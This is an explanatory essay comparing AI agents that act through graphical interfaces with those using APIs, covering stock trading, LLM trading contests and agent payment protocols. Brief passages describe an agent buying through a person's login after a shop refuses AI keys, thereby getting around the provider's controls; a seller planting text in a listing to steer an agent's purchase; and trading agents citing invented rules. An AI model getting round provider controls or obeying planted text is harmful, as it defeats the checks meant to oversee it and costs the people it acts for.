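# Does an AI agent's skill with graphical interfaces mark a threshold when APIs already let software act in the economy?

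## The question and the two routes by which software acts

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen. It reads a picture of the display, chooses the next step and sends back mouse clicks and keystrokes, much as a person would. AI companies began to offer such agents to the public in 2024 and 2025. Long before then, software was already trading shares, moving payments and renting computers without using a screen, because the organisations it deals with publish interfaces meant for programs.

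Skill with graphical interfaces might mark a threshold, a point past which AI systems take part in the economy in a way they could not before, or it might only add to the services an agent can reach. The answer depends a good deal on how software acts through APIs and through graphical interfaces, and on what counts as a threshold.

### One purchase, made twice

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to buy two boxes of printer paper from an online stationery shop. The steps involved are typical.

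The shop may offer an application programming interface, or API: a documented set of requests through which one program can ask another to do something. The documentation lists the requests that the shop accepts, the details each request needs and the replies to expect. The agent picks the request for placing an order, fills in the details and sends it over the internet as text:

```
POST /orders
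Authorization: key 7f3a-91c2
{ "item": "A4-PAPER", "boxes": 2,
  "deliver_to": "main office", "pay_with": "card on file" }
```

The first line names the operation. The second carries a credential, which is a key, token or login that shows a provider (the organisation that runs the service) on whose behalf the request comes. The rest gives the goods, the address and the means of payment. The shop's computer checks the key, checks that each field holds a sensible kind of value, records the order and replies:

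```
{ "order": 58213, "total": "47.80 EUR", "status": "confirmed" }
```

This exchange involves no layout or buttons. If the paper is out of stock, the reply carries an error code in place of an order number, and the agent can act on the code directly. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) therefore call APIs the most legible interface an agent can have. They add that legibility doesn't guarantee correctness. An agent can send a valid request for the wrong paper. If the connection drops and the agent sends the same request again, the office may end up with four boxes.

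The shop also has a website with a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and forms through which a person operates software. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the search box, clicks on it, types "A4 paper" and takes another screenshot to see the result. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model of that name, describes this as a loop of perception, reasoning and action that repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs the user's input. To buy the paper, the agent must close the cookie notice, pick the right product from the results, set the quantity, open the basket, log in, choose an address and click the button that places the order. OpenAI trained its model to wait for the user's confirmation before that last click. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, a text outline of the items on the screen.

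When the agent presses the final button, the browser sends the shop's computer a message much like the one above, and the shop records the same order and charges the same card. But the shop documents its API for outsiders to build on, whereas the message the button sends is meant only for the shop's own web page, and the shop can change it at any time.

Two other interfaces belong in the same category as the API. A command-line interface, or CLI, lets users operate software with typed text commands. If the shop supplied one, the order might be `papershop order A4-PAPER --boxes 2`. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard by which software offers its functions to AI models as callable tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. With an ordinary API, a developer usually reads the documentation beforehand and writes the code that connects the agent to it.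 With MCP, the shop's server gives the agent a list of tools when the agent connects, perhaps one for searching products and one for placing orders, and the model chooses among them. The server can also pause a call to request more input, such as a confirmation. Zhu and Cai caution that the protocol specifies how the two sides exchange messages but does not establish whether the server is trustworthy or the order makes sense.

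An agent can act through an API, a CLI, MCP or any other structured interface (the programmatic route), through the GUI (the screen route), or through both.

### How the routes differ

The fullest conceptual comparison comes from a group at Microsoft. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, start from a task as plain as the paper order, a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with the right credential creates the meeting in a single call. An agent on the screen route opens the calendar page, finds its way to the date, fills in the fields and clicks to save. From there Zhang and colleagues compare the two designs along nine dimensions, of which these bear most on economic life:

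| | Agent using an API | Agent using a GUI |
|---|---|---|
| Works from | Text descriptions of the available calls | Screenshots or accessibility trees |
| Steps for a task | Often a single call | Many clicks and keystrokes |
| Reliability | Generally higher where the API is stable | Lower, since errors compound from step to step |
| Reach | Functions that developers chose to expose | Nearly anything visible on a screen |
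| Access control | The provider can secure each function separately | Hard to fence in; the agent may touch privileged or destructive controls |
| Upkeep | Little, while the API keeps its version | A redesign or a pop-up can break the agent |
| Visibility to the user | Usually out of sight | The user can watch each step and intervene |

Zhang and colleagues reason from the design of each interface and report no trials of their own, so the table's entries are expectations. Its last row is compatible with Zhu and Cai's praise of APIs as legible, despite the apparent conflict, because the two claims concern different observers. A person watching the agent learns more from moving windows than from an API call that shows nothing on screen, while the provider learns more from the call because it arrives with a key and a named operation.

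The two routes can also overlap. Some vendors add a scripting interface to a program built for people, so that an accountant can generate a report for given dates with one command instead of clicking through a series of menus. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an API wrapped around a GUI, where the caller uses a function but the software may still operate the old screens underneath. Microsoft's UFO, an agent for Windows, instead uses an application's API where one exists and falls back on the screen where none does.

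### What every economic action needs

An economic action is one that commits money or obtains goods, services or labour under someone's account. Ordering the paper is an economic action, but comparing paper prices and fixing a spreadsheet formula are not, although an employer may well pay somebody to do both.

Every economic action needs an account, a credential, funds and someone who is liable. In the example, the company has an account with the shop, and the agent gains access to it with a key in the API request or a password on the login page. The money comes from the company's card, and the company is liable for the bill if the agent orders two hundred boxes. The ability to read a web page provides none of these things, so even a model that can operate any screen can't buy anything without a login. A crude script can buy whatever its author specified if it has a valid key and a card on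 file.

Zhu and Cai make the same separation in their definition of an agent, which has four parts: the model; the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its credentials; the environment in which it acts; and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. One part can change without the others, so a model's capability doesn't determine which credentials it has or whether it has the authority to act.

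Software can even hire people through the programmatic route. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, documents an API and an MCP server. Zhu and Cai report that an agent can use them to search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence of the work and release the payment from escrow. They cite a February 2026 preprint that attributed 99 of a sample of 303 RentAHuman tasks to API keys or MCP.

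### Three tests for a threshold

One test is whether skill with graphical interfaces lets software perform a kind of economic action that no program could perform before. The answer depends on how broad the kinds are. If buying from each shop counts as its own kind, every shop without an API supplies a new one, and the test is too easy to be useful. It is more demanding if the kinds are buying, selling, paying, renting and hiring, because the new action must then be of a kind that nobody could automate through a structured interface anywhere.

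Another test is whether the amount of work that agents finish from beginning to end jumps once they can use screens. It could do so without any new kind of act. Zhang and colleagues imagine a bank that automates its loan approvals. A program fetches the applicant's credit score through an API, but the bank's customer database may have no suitable API, so an agent updates it through the web page. Without the agent, a clerk has to handle part of every file. The agent's only new ability is filling in a form, but that lets the whole file go through unattended.

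Wider reach can also fail to produce more finished work because the agent may not be reliable enough to work unsupervised. Zhu and Cai show that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on one run, and its errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that gets nine in ten orders right would then get ten consecutive orders right only about 35 per cent of the time.

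The remaining test is whether screen skill changes who decides that software may act. With an API, the provider issues the keys, limits what each key permits and can withdraw it. On the screen route, an agent can use a login that the provider gave to a person, so in practice that person may make the decision. Suppose the stationery shop refuses keys to AI agents, and the agent buys the paper through the website with the office manager's password. The purchase is ordinary and saves the manager a few minutes at most, but the shop's refusal did not prevent it. Zhu and Cai warn of this danger when they write that a screen fallback without the same policy checks becomes "a path around controls rather than a compatibility mechanism".

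The shop and the bank show why the answer to one test can't be inferred from the answer to another. Output could rise sharply at the bank while the bank stays in charge of its own software, whereas at the shop output barely changes but control weakens. Zhu and Cai similarly object that the word "autonomy" conflates better choices by the model, access to more tools and stronger checks on what the system does.

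### Who holds what

The most ambitious view is that screen skill opens general office work to AI. Its best-known corporate statement is OpenAI's announcement of January 2025, which presents the screen, mouse and keyboard as a "universal interface". It calls the capability "the next step in AI development" because a model can now use the tools that people already use. The announcement never mentions office work. Its sample tasks include a grocery list, a playlist and a search for a house in Seattle, and at launch the model declined banking transactions. An earlier forecast, from June 2024, deals with office work more directly. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI was on its way to becoming a "drop-in remote worker", which would join video calls, message colleagues and use the company's own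 software. He expected businesses to struggle to fit weaker systems into their routines, but to be able to add a remote worker as they would a new employee. The gain in economic value might therefore be "somewhat discontinuous". This prediction is about finished work, and using a computer was only one of the three abilities it required, "perhaps the most straightforward" of them. The others were learning a company's context, as a new hire does, and working on a problem for weeks.

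On a more modest view, skill with graphical interfaces mainly extends the range of software an agent can use. Zhang and colleagues recommend APIs wherever good ones exist, GUI agents for old or closed software, and a mixture of the two where an API covers only part of the job. Zhu and Cai describe the choice as "a trade between explicit semantics and interface coverage", in which an agent using the GUI gives up precise, checkable requests and gains access to nearly every visible control. *Why I'm Still Bullish on GUI Agents in 2026* (2026), a personal blog post, gives an example in which employees log in to a remote Windows desktop and open a decades-old program to approve reimbursements. The program has no API and no web page whose code a script could use.

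Investors also make the argument from reach. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They have a stake in the answer, since the article ends by inviting founders who build such agents to get in touch. They point to the long tail of tools with no API or a restricted one, and to the large, old systems at the core of many companies. They also call computer use "the key enabler of true agents" and a "step-change", because an agent that can operate such software can finish a whole workflow. They therefore hold both views, as does OpenAI, whose announcement closes with an appeal to the long tail. The views are compatible because the optimists expect greater reach to lead to more finished work.

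The last view is that screen skill makes no difference in kind. The paper order supports a strong version of this view. The shop receives the same order by either route, and the account, credential, funds and liable party are the same, so the screen only adds a slower way to do what software could already do. Nobody appears to have defended this in print as a general claim about the economy. It would also answer only the test about new kinds of act, not those about finished work and control.

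The closest existing work consists of engineering arguments about which interface agents should use. Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, from the University of Hong Kong, call the GUI "the wrong default control surface" for many agent workflows. They find the code behind a program's buttons, map the buttons to its commands, and give the agent a command-line tool that drives the real program. They argue that if software can inspect a finished spreadsheet or diagram without viewing it on screen, it can often construct one that way too. But they keep the GUI as a fallback where the underlying code is out of reach, and most of their worked examples, such as the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice, run on the user's own machine, where no outside provider has to agree, as a shop or a bank would. *ASIL* (2026), which proposes a similar replacement for screenshots and clicks,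 also acknowledges that a large body of software functions remains "trapped behind human-oriented GUIs".

Blunter scepticism about GUI agents mostly appears in print second-hand. *The Case for GUI Agents*, a blog post by Simular, which sells such agents, asks why anyone should keep investing in screens if agents that write code already handle 80 per cent of important tasks. The figure is part of an objection that the post sets out to answer, and the post recommends using the terminal where possible and the GUI where necessary. It also reports doubts among academics, but these concern the difficulty of publishing in a crowded field, not economic irrelevance. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls these agents "a bridge technology", useful until developers rebuild operating systems and applications for machine users. On that account, screen skill matters now but will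 matter less as more services offer interfaces built for agents.

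## Trading by algorithm

Stock exchanges offer some of the best evidence of how much software can do in the economy by the programmatic route alone.

### One order, from price to settlement

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares in a company listed in New York. A single order for the whole amount could push the price down, so the fund's broker runs a program that sells a nearly equal slice every five minutes. The trading session lasts six and a half hours, which allows 78 slices, so the program sells 1,282 shares in 74 of them and 1,283 in the other four.

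The exchange publishes market data as a continuous stream of messages with the prices at which others are offering to buy and sell, and the program keeps the latest prices in memory. Every five minutes it applies its decision rule. The simplest rule sets the size of the next order by dividing the unsold shares by the number of slices remaining. If only 900 shares of the first slice sell, 99,100 remain for 77 slices, and the next order rises to 1,287 shares.

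If the best offer to buy is $40.00, the program writes an order message. Many brokers and exchanges use a standard called FIX, in which numbered fields stand for the parts of an order. Somewhat shortened, the first slice looks like this:

```
35=D | 55=XYZ | 54=2 | 38=1282 | 40=2 | 44=40.00 | 59=3
```

The fields describe a new limit order to sell 1,282 shares of XYZ at $40.00 or better, and to cancel any shares that do not trade immediately. A full message also identifies the sender.

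Before the order reaches the exchange, the broker's software runs a pre-trade risk check. It compares the order's value, here $51,280, with the client's limits, checks that the price is close to the market price and looks for accidental duplicates. An order that passes goes to the exchange's matching engine, a program that ranks waiting orders by price and then usually by arrival time. The engine pairs the sale with the best waiting offers to buy. The exchange then reports each trade, called a fill, and the slicing program subtracts the shares sold from its running total. Settlement, the transfer of shares for cash, follows through a clearing house, in the United States normally on the next business day.

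People set the instruction and the limits, and somebody may watch the results, but no step requires a screen. The account, credential, funds and liable party are in place beforehand, as they were in the printer paper example.

Estimates of how much trading is done by algorithm depend on what is counted. Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *Algorithmic Trading and the Market for Liquidity*, studied the thirty largest German shares on Deutsche Börse in January 2008. Algorithms accounted for 52 per cent of the volume of orders that traded at the market price and 64 per cent of the volume of those that waited at a stated price. The European Securities and Markets Authority (2014), in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, studied only high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, in a sample of shares from nine EU countries in May 2013. High-frequency trading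 made up 24 per cent of the value traded when measured by the activity of specialist firms, and 43 per cent when identified by how briefly orders last. These figures are old, but they show that algorithms accounted for around half of the activity in a major market well before language models could trade.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The slicing program stops at 100,000 shares because it counts what it has sold. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large American broker-dealer, traded without such a count. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

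Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the router's servers. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the step that counted filled shares to another part of the code and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

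When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached that server. It kept sending child orders for them, regardless of how many shares had already traded. In about 45 minutes the router produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others, and eventually lost more than $460 million. A person entering one order every ten seconds would need about fifteen months without sleep to enter 4 million.

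Only the staff used screens in this episode, and the screens did not help them much. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. Senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring display, but it did not show the applicable limits, lagged in heavy trading and could not block orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

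Knight's defective program could commit billions of dollars without any intelligence because it had market access and Knight's capital, and because no automatic check screened the router's orders before they reached the exchanges. The scale of an economic action can therefore be a poor guide to the capability of the software behind it.

### What the rules require

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers and dealers that trade securities directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that give customers access.

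Such a firm must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates. It must document these controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The *Market Access Rule* page of FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, also points firms to a registration requirement for people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms.

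Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule but did not certify that its controls complied. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European Union's equivalent is MiFID II, its second directive on markets in financial instruments, which has applied since January 2018. It defines trading as algorithmic when a computer determines features of an order, such as the timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Article 17 requires investment firms that trade this way to notify their regulator and the trading venue, test their systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and plan for breakdowns. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 adds real-time monitoring, a yearly self-assessment, caps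 on order value, order volume and message traffic, and a "kill" function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders.

Both regimes regulate the firm that sends the order and let that firm choose how its software decides. The European definition covers a language model that picks a price and quantity, just as it covers a program that follows a five-minute schedule.

### Language models with real money

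Since 2025, several groups have replaced the decision rule with a general language model. Other software still gathers the prices and submits the orders, but the model chooses what to trade, when and how much.

The best-known contests are those of Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first, held in autumn 2025, in which six models could buy, sell short, hold or close positions in six cryptocurrencies. Each had $10,000 and received the same prompt and numerical market data. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports the results. In a later round, eight models traded US technology shares in four contests, with variations such as defensive instructions or high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) carried Bloomberg's account of that round.

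In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on the outcome of events. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received prices and a list of its positions, could search the web, and chose its trades. The models could not call the exchange directly, so surrounding software checked each order against the available cash and a cap of 15 per cent of the account per market, then sent it through the exchange's API. The same models later traded real money on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves.

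The largest trial was DX Terminal Pro, in which users put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts and left the buying and selling to agents. Users set five sliders and wrote a strategy in plain language, but could not pick individual trades. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, who work for the company that ran the platform, reported the results in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026).

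| Trial | Stake and market | Length | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round | $10,000 for each of six models; cryptocurrencies | Just over two weeks | Two gained, four lost; range +22% to −63% | Benzinga |
| Alpha Arena, stock contests | $10,000 per contest for each of eight models | Two weeks | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third of all capital lost | ThinkAdvisor |
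| Kalshi | $10,000 for each of six models; event contracts | 57 days | All lost, between 16.0% and 30.8% | *Prediction Arena* |
| Polymarket | The same six models, real money | Four weeks | Average −1.1%; one model made no trades | *Prediction Arena* |
| DX Terminal Pro | 4,984 ether across 3,505 accounts; 12 memecoins | 21 days | 16.2% of accounts in profit | Barton and colleagues |

Most of these accounts did badly as investments. They are still clear cases of economic action, since even a losing trade commits money. On DX Terminal Pro alone, the agents took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, worth about $20 million in trades, without a person choosing any of them.

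The results are much weaker evidence of which model trades well, or whether any does. If each of six traders had an even chance of making money, two or fewer would succeed about a third of the time, so the first Alpha Arena result would not be unusual. The stock contests produced 32 results, but all came from the same eight models in the same fortnight. One model, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests and averaged a 12 per cent gain, according to Nof1's founder, whose post ForkLog reproduced. Two of the other 28 results were profitable. A version of Grok 4.20 also traded on Kalshi, in a trial that would have looked like a second success if it had ended on 6 February 2026, when the model was up 15.5 per cent. On 9 March it was down 20.0 per cent.

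The 3,505 accounts on DX Terminal Pro provide far fewer than 3,505 independent tests, because every agent used the same Qwen model in the same small market. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues argue that researchers should count market days rather than trades, because positions opened on the same day rise and fall together. On their later platform, which used mostly paper money, identical prompt templates still produced results about $3,500 apart. DX Terminal Pro also charged 2.3 per cent per swap, so buying and then selling cost about 4.5 per cent before any change in price.

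*When Agents Trade* (2025) provides some contrary evidence, reporting that agents traded profitably at live prices, with one system gaining 8.61 per cent on Tesla shares. But Barton and colleagues describe its market as simulated, and live prices don't reproduce the difficulty of finding a counterparty. Newer models may also do better than those in the contests. Barton and colleagues looked for a difference by replaying 416 recorded situations to three leading models in June 2026 and found no measurable gap in the quality of their choices, though a replay of one company's scenarios can't settle how a model would trade live.

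The models had prices, balances and a working way to place orders, so lack of access does not explain their losses. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that models misjudge how much each market signal matters, mistime trades, choose the wrong sizes and trade too often. Using a broker's website instead would not correct these errors.

### From narrow programs to general models

Software can trade billions of dollars at great speed without a screen or approval for each step. Someone who thinks screen skill marks a threshold can accept this and still object that it is irrelevant. The slicing program has one goal, fixed in advance, and works in a venue designed for programs, and a licensed firm answers for it. Screen skill is supposed to let software work as broadly as an office worker, who moves between dozens of services, few of them prepared for automation.

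A general model can send orders through the same gateway, which answers the point about fixed goals fairly well. On DX Terminal Pro, users set the goal in writing, and the same model could follow thousands of different strategies without anyone writing a new program for each.

This flexibility also brought mistakes that the slicing program could not make. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests before launch, 57 per cent of sell decisions cited rules the agents had invented. Changes to the prompt cut this to 3 per cent. When the developers moved one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of reasoning traces that cited fees rose from 3 to 74 per cent. A risk check of the kind Knight lacked would not catch a sale based on an invented rule if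 the order's size and price were normal.

The reply only partly holds for the licensed firm, which may handle an agent's orders without taking responsibility for the decisions behind them. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood let customers connect outside AI agents to a separate trading account through MCP, initially for shares only. SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) contrasts this with scraping the app or relying on unofficial APIs. A registered broker still handles the orders, and the agent can spend only what the customer puts into the account. But Robinhood (2026) states in its disclosures that it does not supervise or audit the agents, and that customers assume all the risk of their orders.

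Use of the service has grown quickly from nothing. Robinhood counted more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers. The Information reported that people were mostly experimenting with them. By October, more than 150,000 customers had opened an agent account, according to a company figure cited in finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026). Neither figure measures how much money the agents move.

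Connecting a general model to an order gateway makes its decisions more flexible, but the model can still do only what the gateway permits. An agent on DX Terminal Pro could only buy, sell or observe at each turn. It could swap tokens in the user's account but could not withdraw funds, change settings or call other contracts. The Kalshi models likewise had a short list of approved tools.

So a general model can take economic actions without using a screen, and software could already buy and sell before models learned to use graphical interfaces. But trading does not show that such a model could do a whole office job through APIs, because the job may depend on services that have never built one.

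## Payments and cloud servers bought through APIs

Businesses have automated card payments and cloud server rentals for years. Both are more ordinary than stock trading, which might be a special case because only licensed firms connect directly to an exchange. Since 2025, payment and AI companies have also published protocols that let an AI agent pay a seller it has never dealt with.

### Charging a card on file

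After the office manager's agent ordered printer paper with `"pay_with": "card on file"`, the shop still had to collect €47.80. Many online shops collect payments through a company such as Stripe, which documents each step.

Before any of this, the manager has to save a card by typing its number into a form that Stripe supplies for the shop's web page. The form sends the number directly to Stripe, and the shop keeps an identifier for the card. According to Stripe's *Save a customer's payment method without making a payment*, the shop must get the customer's consent to later charges and state in its terms when it expects to charge the card and how it calculates the amount.

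To take the money, the shop's computer sends Stripe a request. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
POST /v1/payment_intents
Authorization: the shop's secret key
Idempotency-Key: 9f2c-71ab-04d8
amount=4780  currency=eur
customer=cus_81  payment_method=pm_42
off_session=true  confirm=true
```

The amount is in cents. The `off_session` setting indicates that the customer isn't there to answer questions from the bank, and `confirm` makes Stripe attempt the payment at once. If the bank approves, the payment's status changes to `succeeded`.

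If the bank requires the cardholder to prove their identity, the request fails with the code `authentication_required`, and the manager has to come back to do so. European rules require a two-factor check for many online payments, but Stripe explains that later charges to a properly saved card can qualify as "merchant-initiated" and skip it. After a person completes one check, many later payments can therefore go through without anyone taking part.

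Stripe then sends the shop a webhook, a message to a web address the shop has chosen. When the shop's software receives the message `payment_intent.succeeded`, it sends the paper. Stripe's *Payment status updates* advises shops to wait for this message rather than rely on the customer's browser, because a customer can close the page before the order goes through. A bank debit may remain in `processing` for several days.

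The idempotency key on the third line deals with the dropped connection that could have left the office with four boxes of paper. If the shop gets no reply, it sends the request again with the same key. Stripe recognises the key and returns the result of the first attempt without charging the card again. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that reusing the key with a different amount produces an error. In the older version of the API, Stripe can delete a key after 24 hours, and a retry after the deletion counts as a new payment.

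The key doesn't help if an AI agent loses track of its work and orders the paper again. The second order is a new request with a new key, so Stripe treats it as a separate sale.

In this arrangement, the seller starts the payment, using its own credential and a card the customer has already saved with it. This suits subscriptions and repeat orders. An agent buying from an unfamiliar seller needs another way to show that it is allowed to spend someone's money.

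### Protocols for agents that pay

The simplest approach is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and left almost unused.

Suppose an agent wants a company's accounts from a data service that charges one cent per report. It requests the report, and the service replies with code 402 and a `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header that gives the price and the means of payment. The agent's software signs an authorisation to transfer one cent from a crypto wallet, then repeats the request with the authorisation in a `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header. PayAI, a company that supports such payments, documents this sequence. The service can pass the signed authorisation to a facilitator, a third party that checks it and submits the transfer to a blockchain. Payment is usually in USDC, a digital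 token meant to be worth one dollar.

The agent needs a wallet but no account with the data service, according to documentation from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. When an agent runs unattended, its own software controls the wallet's signing key and so authorises each payment. Each signature covers a stated amount, and the wallet's balance limits the total, so an owner who puts in $20 can lose no more than $20 unless something refills the wallet. The Machine Payments Protocol works similarly but accepts other means of payment, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu et al., 2026).

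A payment from a wallet shows only that the owner's software agreed to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is for purchases in which the seller and the payment company also want evidence of what the user approved. Its central document is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy or pay. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Google released in April 2026, which lets an agent buy after the user has left.

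Suppose the manager is about to go on holiday and wants two boxes of paper for at most €50. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Under the AP2 specification, these can include limits such as a budget and a list of permitted payment methods. An interface that no language model controls shows the limits to the manager, who approves them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

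After the manager leaves, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs the final checkout. The agent uses its own key to sign two "closed" mandates for that checkout. Both contain a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the shop's signed checkout, so neither is valid for another basket. The company that holds the manager's card details checks the payment mandate against the limits and issues a credential for this purchase alone. The shop checks the other mandate, its payment processor takes the money, and both return signed receipts. If the manager stays for the whole purchase, the open mandates are unnecessary because the manager approves the actual basket.

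The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), published by OpenAI and Stripe in September 2025, is closer to an ordinary online checkout. The agent asks the merchant's computer to create a checkout session, updates it with details such as the quantity and address, then completes or cancels it. The merchant's record of the session determines what is in the order and what it costs. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a study of online fashion shopping, lists these checkout operations and points out that neither ACP nor AP2 specifies whether the product that arrives matches its description.

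To pay, the agent sends a token instead of the card number. Jiang and colleagues report that the token works only for a given amount, currency, merchant and checkout session, and only until it expires, so a thief could not use it at another shop. In *Agentic commerce in production*, OpenAI tells merchants to test that a repeated request with the same idempotency key returns the same result. Shoppers confirmed each order in Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature for which the two companies built the protocol.

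In April 2025, Visa announced Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Mastercard Agent Pay. Both schemes give an approved agent a token to use in place of the card number. The card's issuer can then recognise the agent's purchases and apply the limits the cardholder has set. The payment still travels over the ordinary card network, and the merchant still has to accept the order.

These limits constrain what an agent can spend, but they can't ensure that it spends well. A seller could plant text in a product listing that persuades the agent to choose overpriced paper. If the price is still below €50, the agent will sign a valid mandate. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2, many of which arise before anyone signs anything, and demonstrated on a test system the eight they rated most serious.

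Jiang and colleagues checked x402, AP2, ACP and the Machine Payments Protocol with Tamarin, software that searches for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. They report 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, in which each step can be valid even though the payment or delivery differs from what the user authorised. These are weaknesses in specifications and software, not recorded thefts.

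### Real purchases and artificial ones

Payments through x402 appear on public blockchains, where anyone can count them. Jiang and colleagues call the protocol's adoption "substantial" and cite the protocol's own figure of more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. Such a count is poor evidence of adoption because facilitators pay the blockchain fees, so a user can make millions of tiny payments at almost no cost.

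Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments totalling $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. They then traced where the money came from and where it went afterwards.

| What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Value |
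|---|---|---|
| A wallet paying itself, or money that never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Payment within a group of linked wallets | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Payment to someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times. Another operator set up 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own address, and 98 per cent of that money went back to the wallet that had funded the 337. Ling and colleagues calculate that blockchain fees for all 136.7 million payments totalled only about $356,000.

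Payments within a linked group might be real purchases recorded by a company that manages wallets for many customers, so Ling and colleagues count the second and third rows as possibly independent. Together these rows total $20.3 million, or about $72,000 a day. Only $187,861, or about $670 a day, demonstrably went from an apparently unconnected payer to a service in the main public catalogue. The range is wide because the blockchain doesn't record what a payment was for, and some recipients outside the catalogue may be private services.

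Even the higher figure does not measure what AI agents bought, because a simple script with a wallet leaves the same trace as a language model. Ling and colleagues also trained models to recognise suspicious behaviour, and these models flagged 88 per cent of the payers in the third row. The researchers treat this as a rough estimate, because genuine agents can also make small, identical payments at regular intervals.

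Few sellers in the catalogue appear to earn much. Its 25,163 services on Base collected payment through only 811 addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, just over half still responded with a request for payment.

Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?* is more favourable. It cites data from the analytics firm Artemis that put artificial activity at about 90 per cent in the early days and between 20 and 30 per cent by spring 2026, while the total number of transactions fell. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ling and colleagues, whose totals cover the whole period and include the burst of self-payments in November. The remaining traffic may be healthier, but a falling share of fake payments doesn't show how many real ones there are.

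ACP had a more prominent launch. Fortune (2025) reported that Instant Checkout began with Etsy sellers and that OpenAI planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants "soon". OpenAI withdrew the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. TechRound reports that few merchants were using it, and that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. OpenAI told The Information that checkout was moving to apps, and The Keyword explains that shoppers now finish their orders on retailers' apps or websites. OpenAI and Stripe are still working on the protocol.

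The marketing executive Leigh McKenzie told Search Engine Land that shoppers trust familiar checkouts and that keeping accurate data on tens of millions of products is very hard. Neither problem is a flaw in the API itself, but the retreat sent purchases back to pages designed for people. An agent completing such a purchase without the shopper would need to use the graphical interface.

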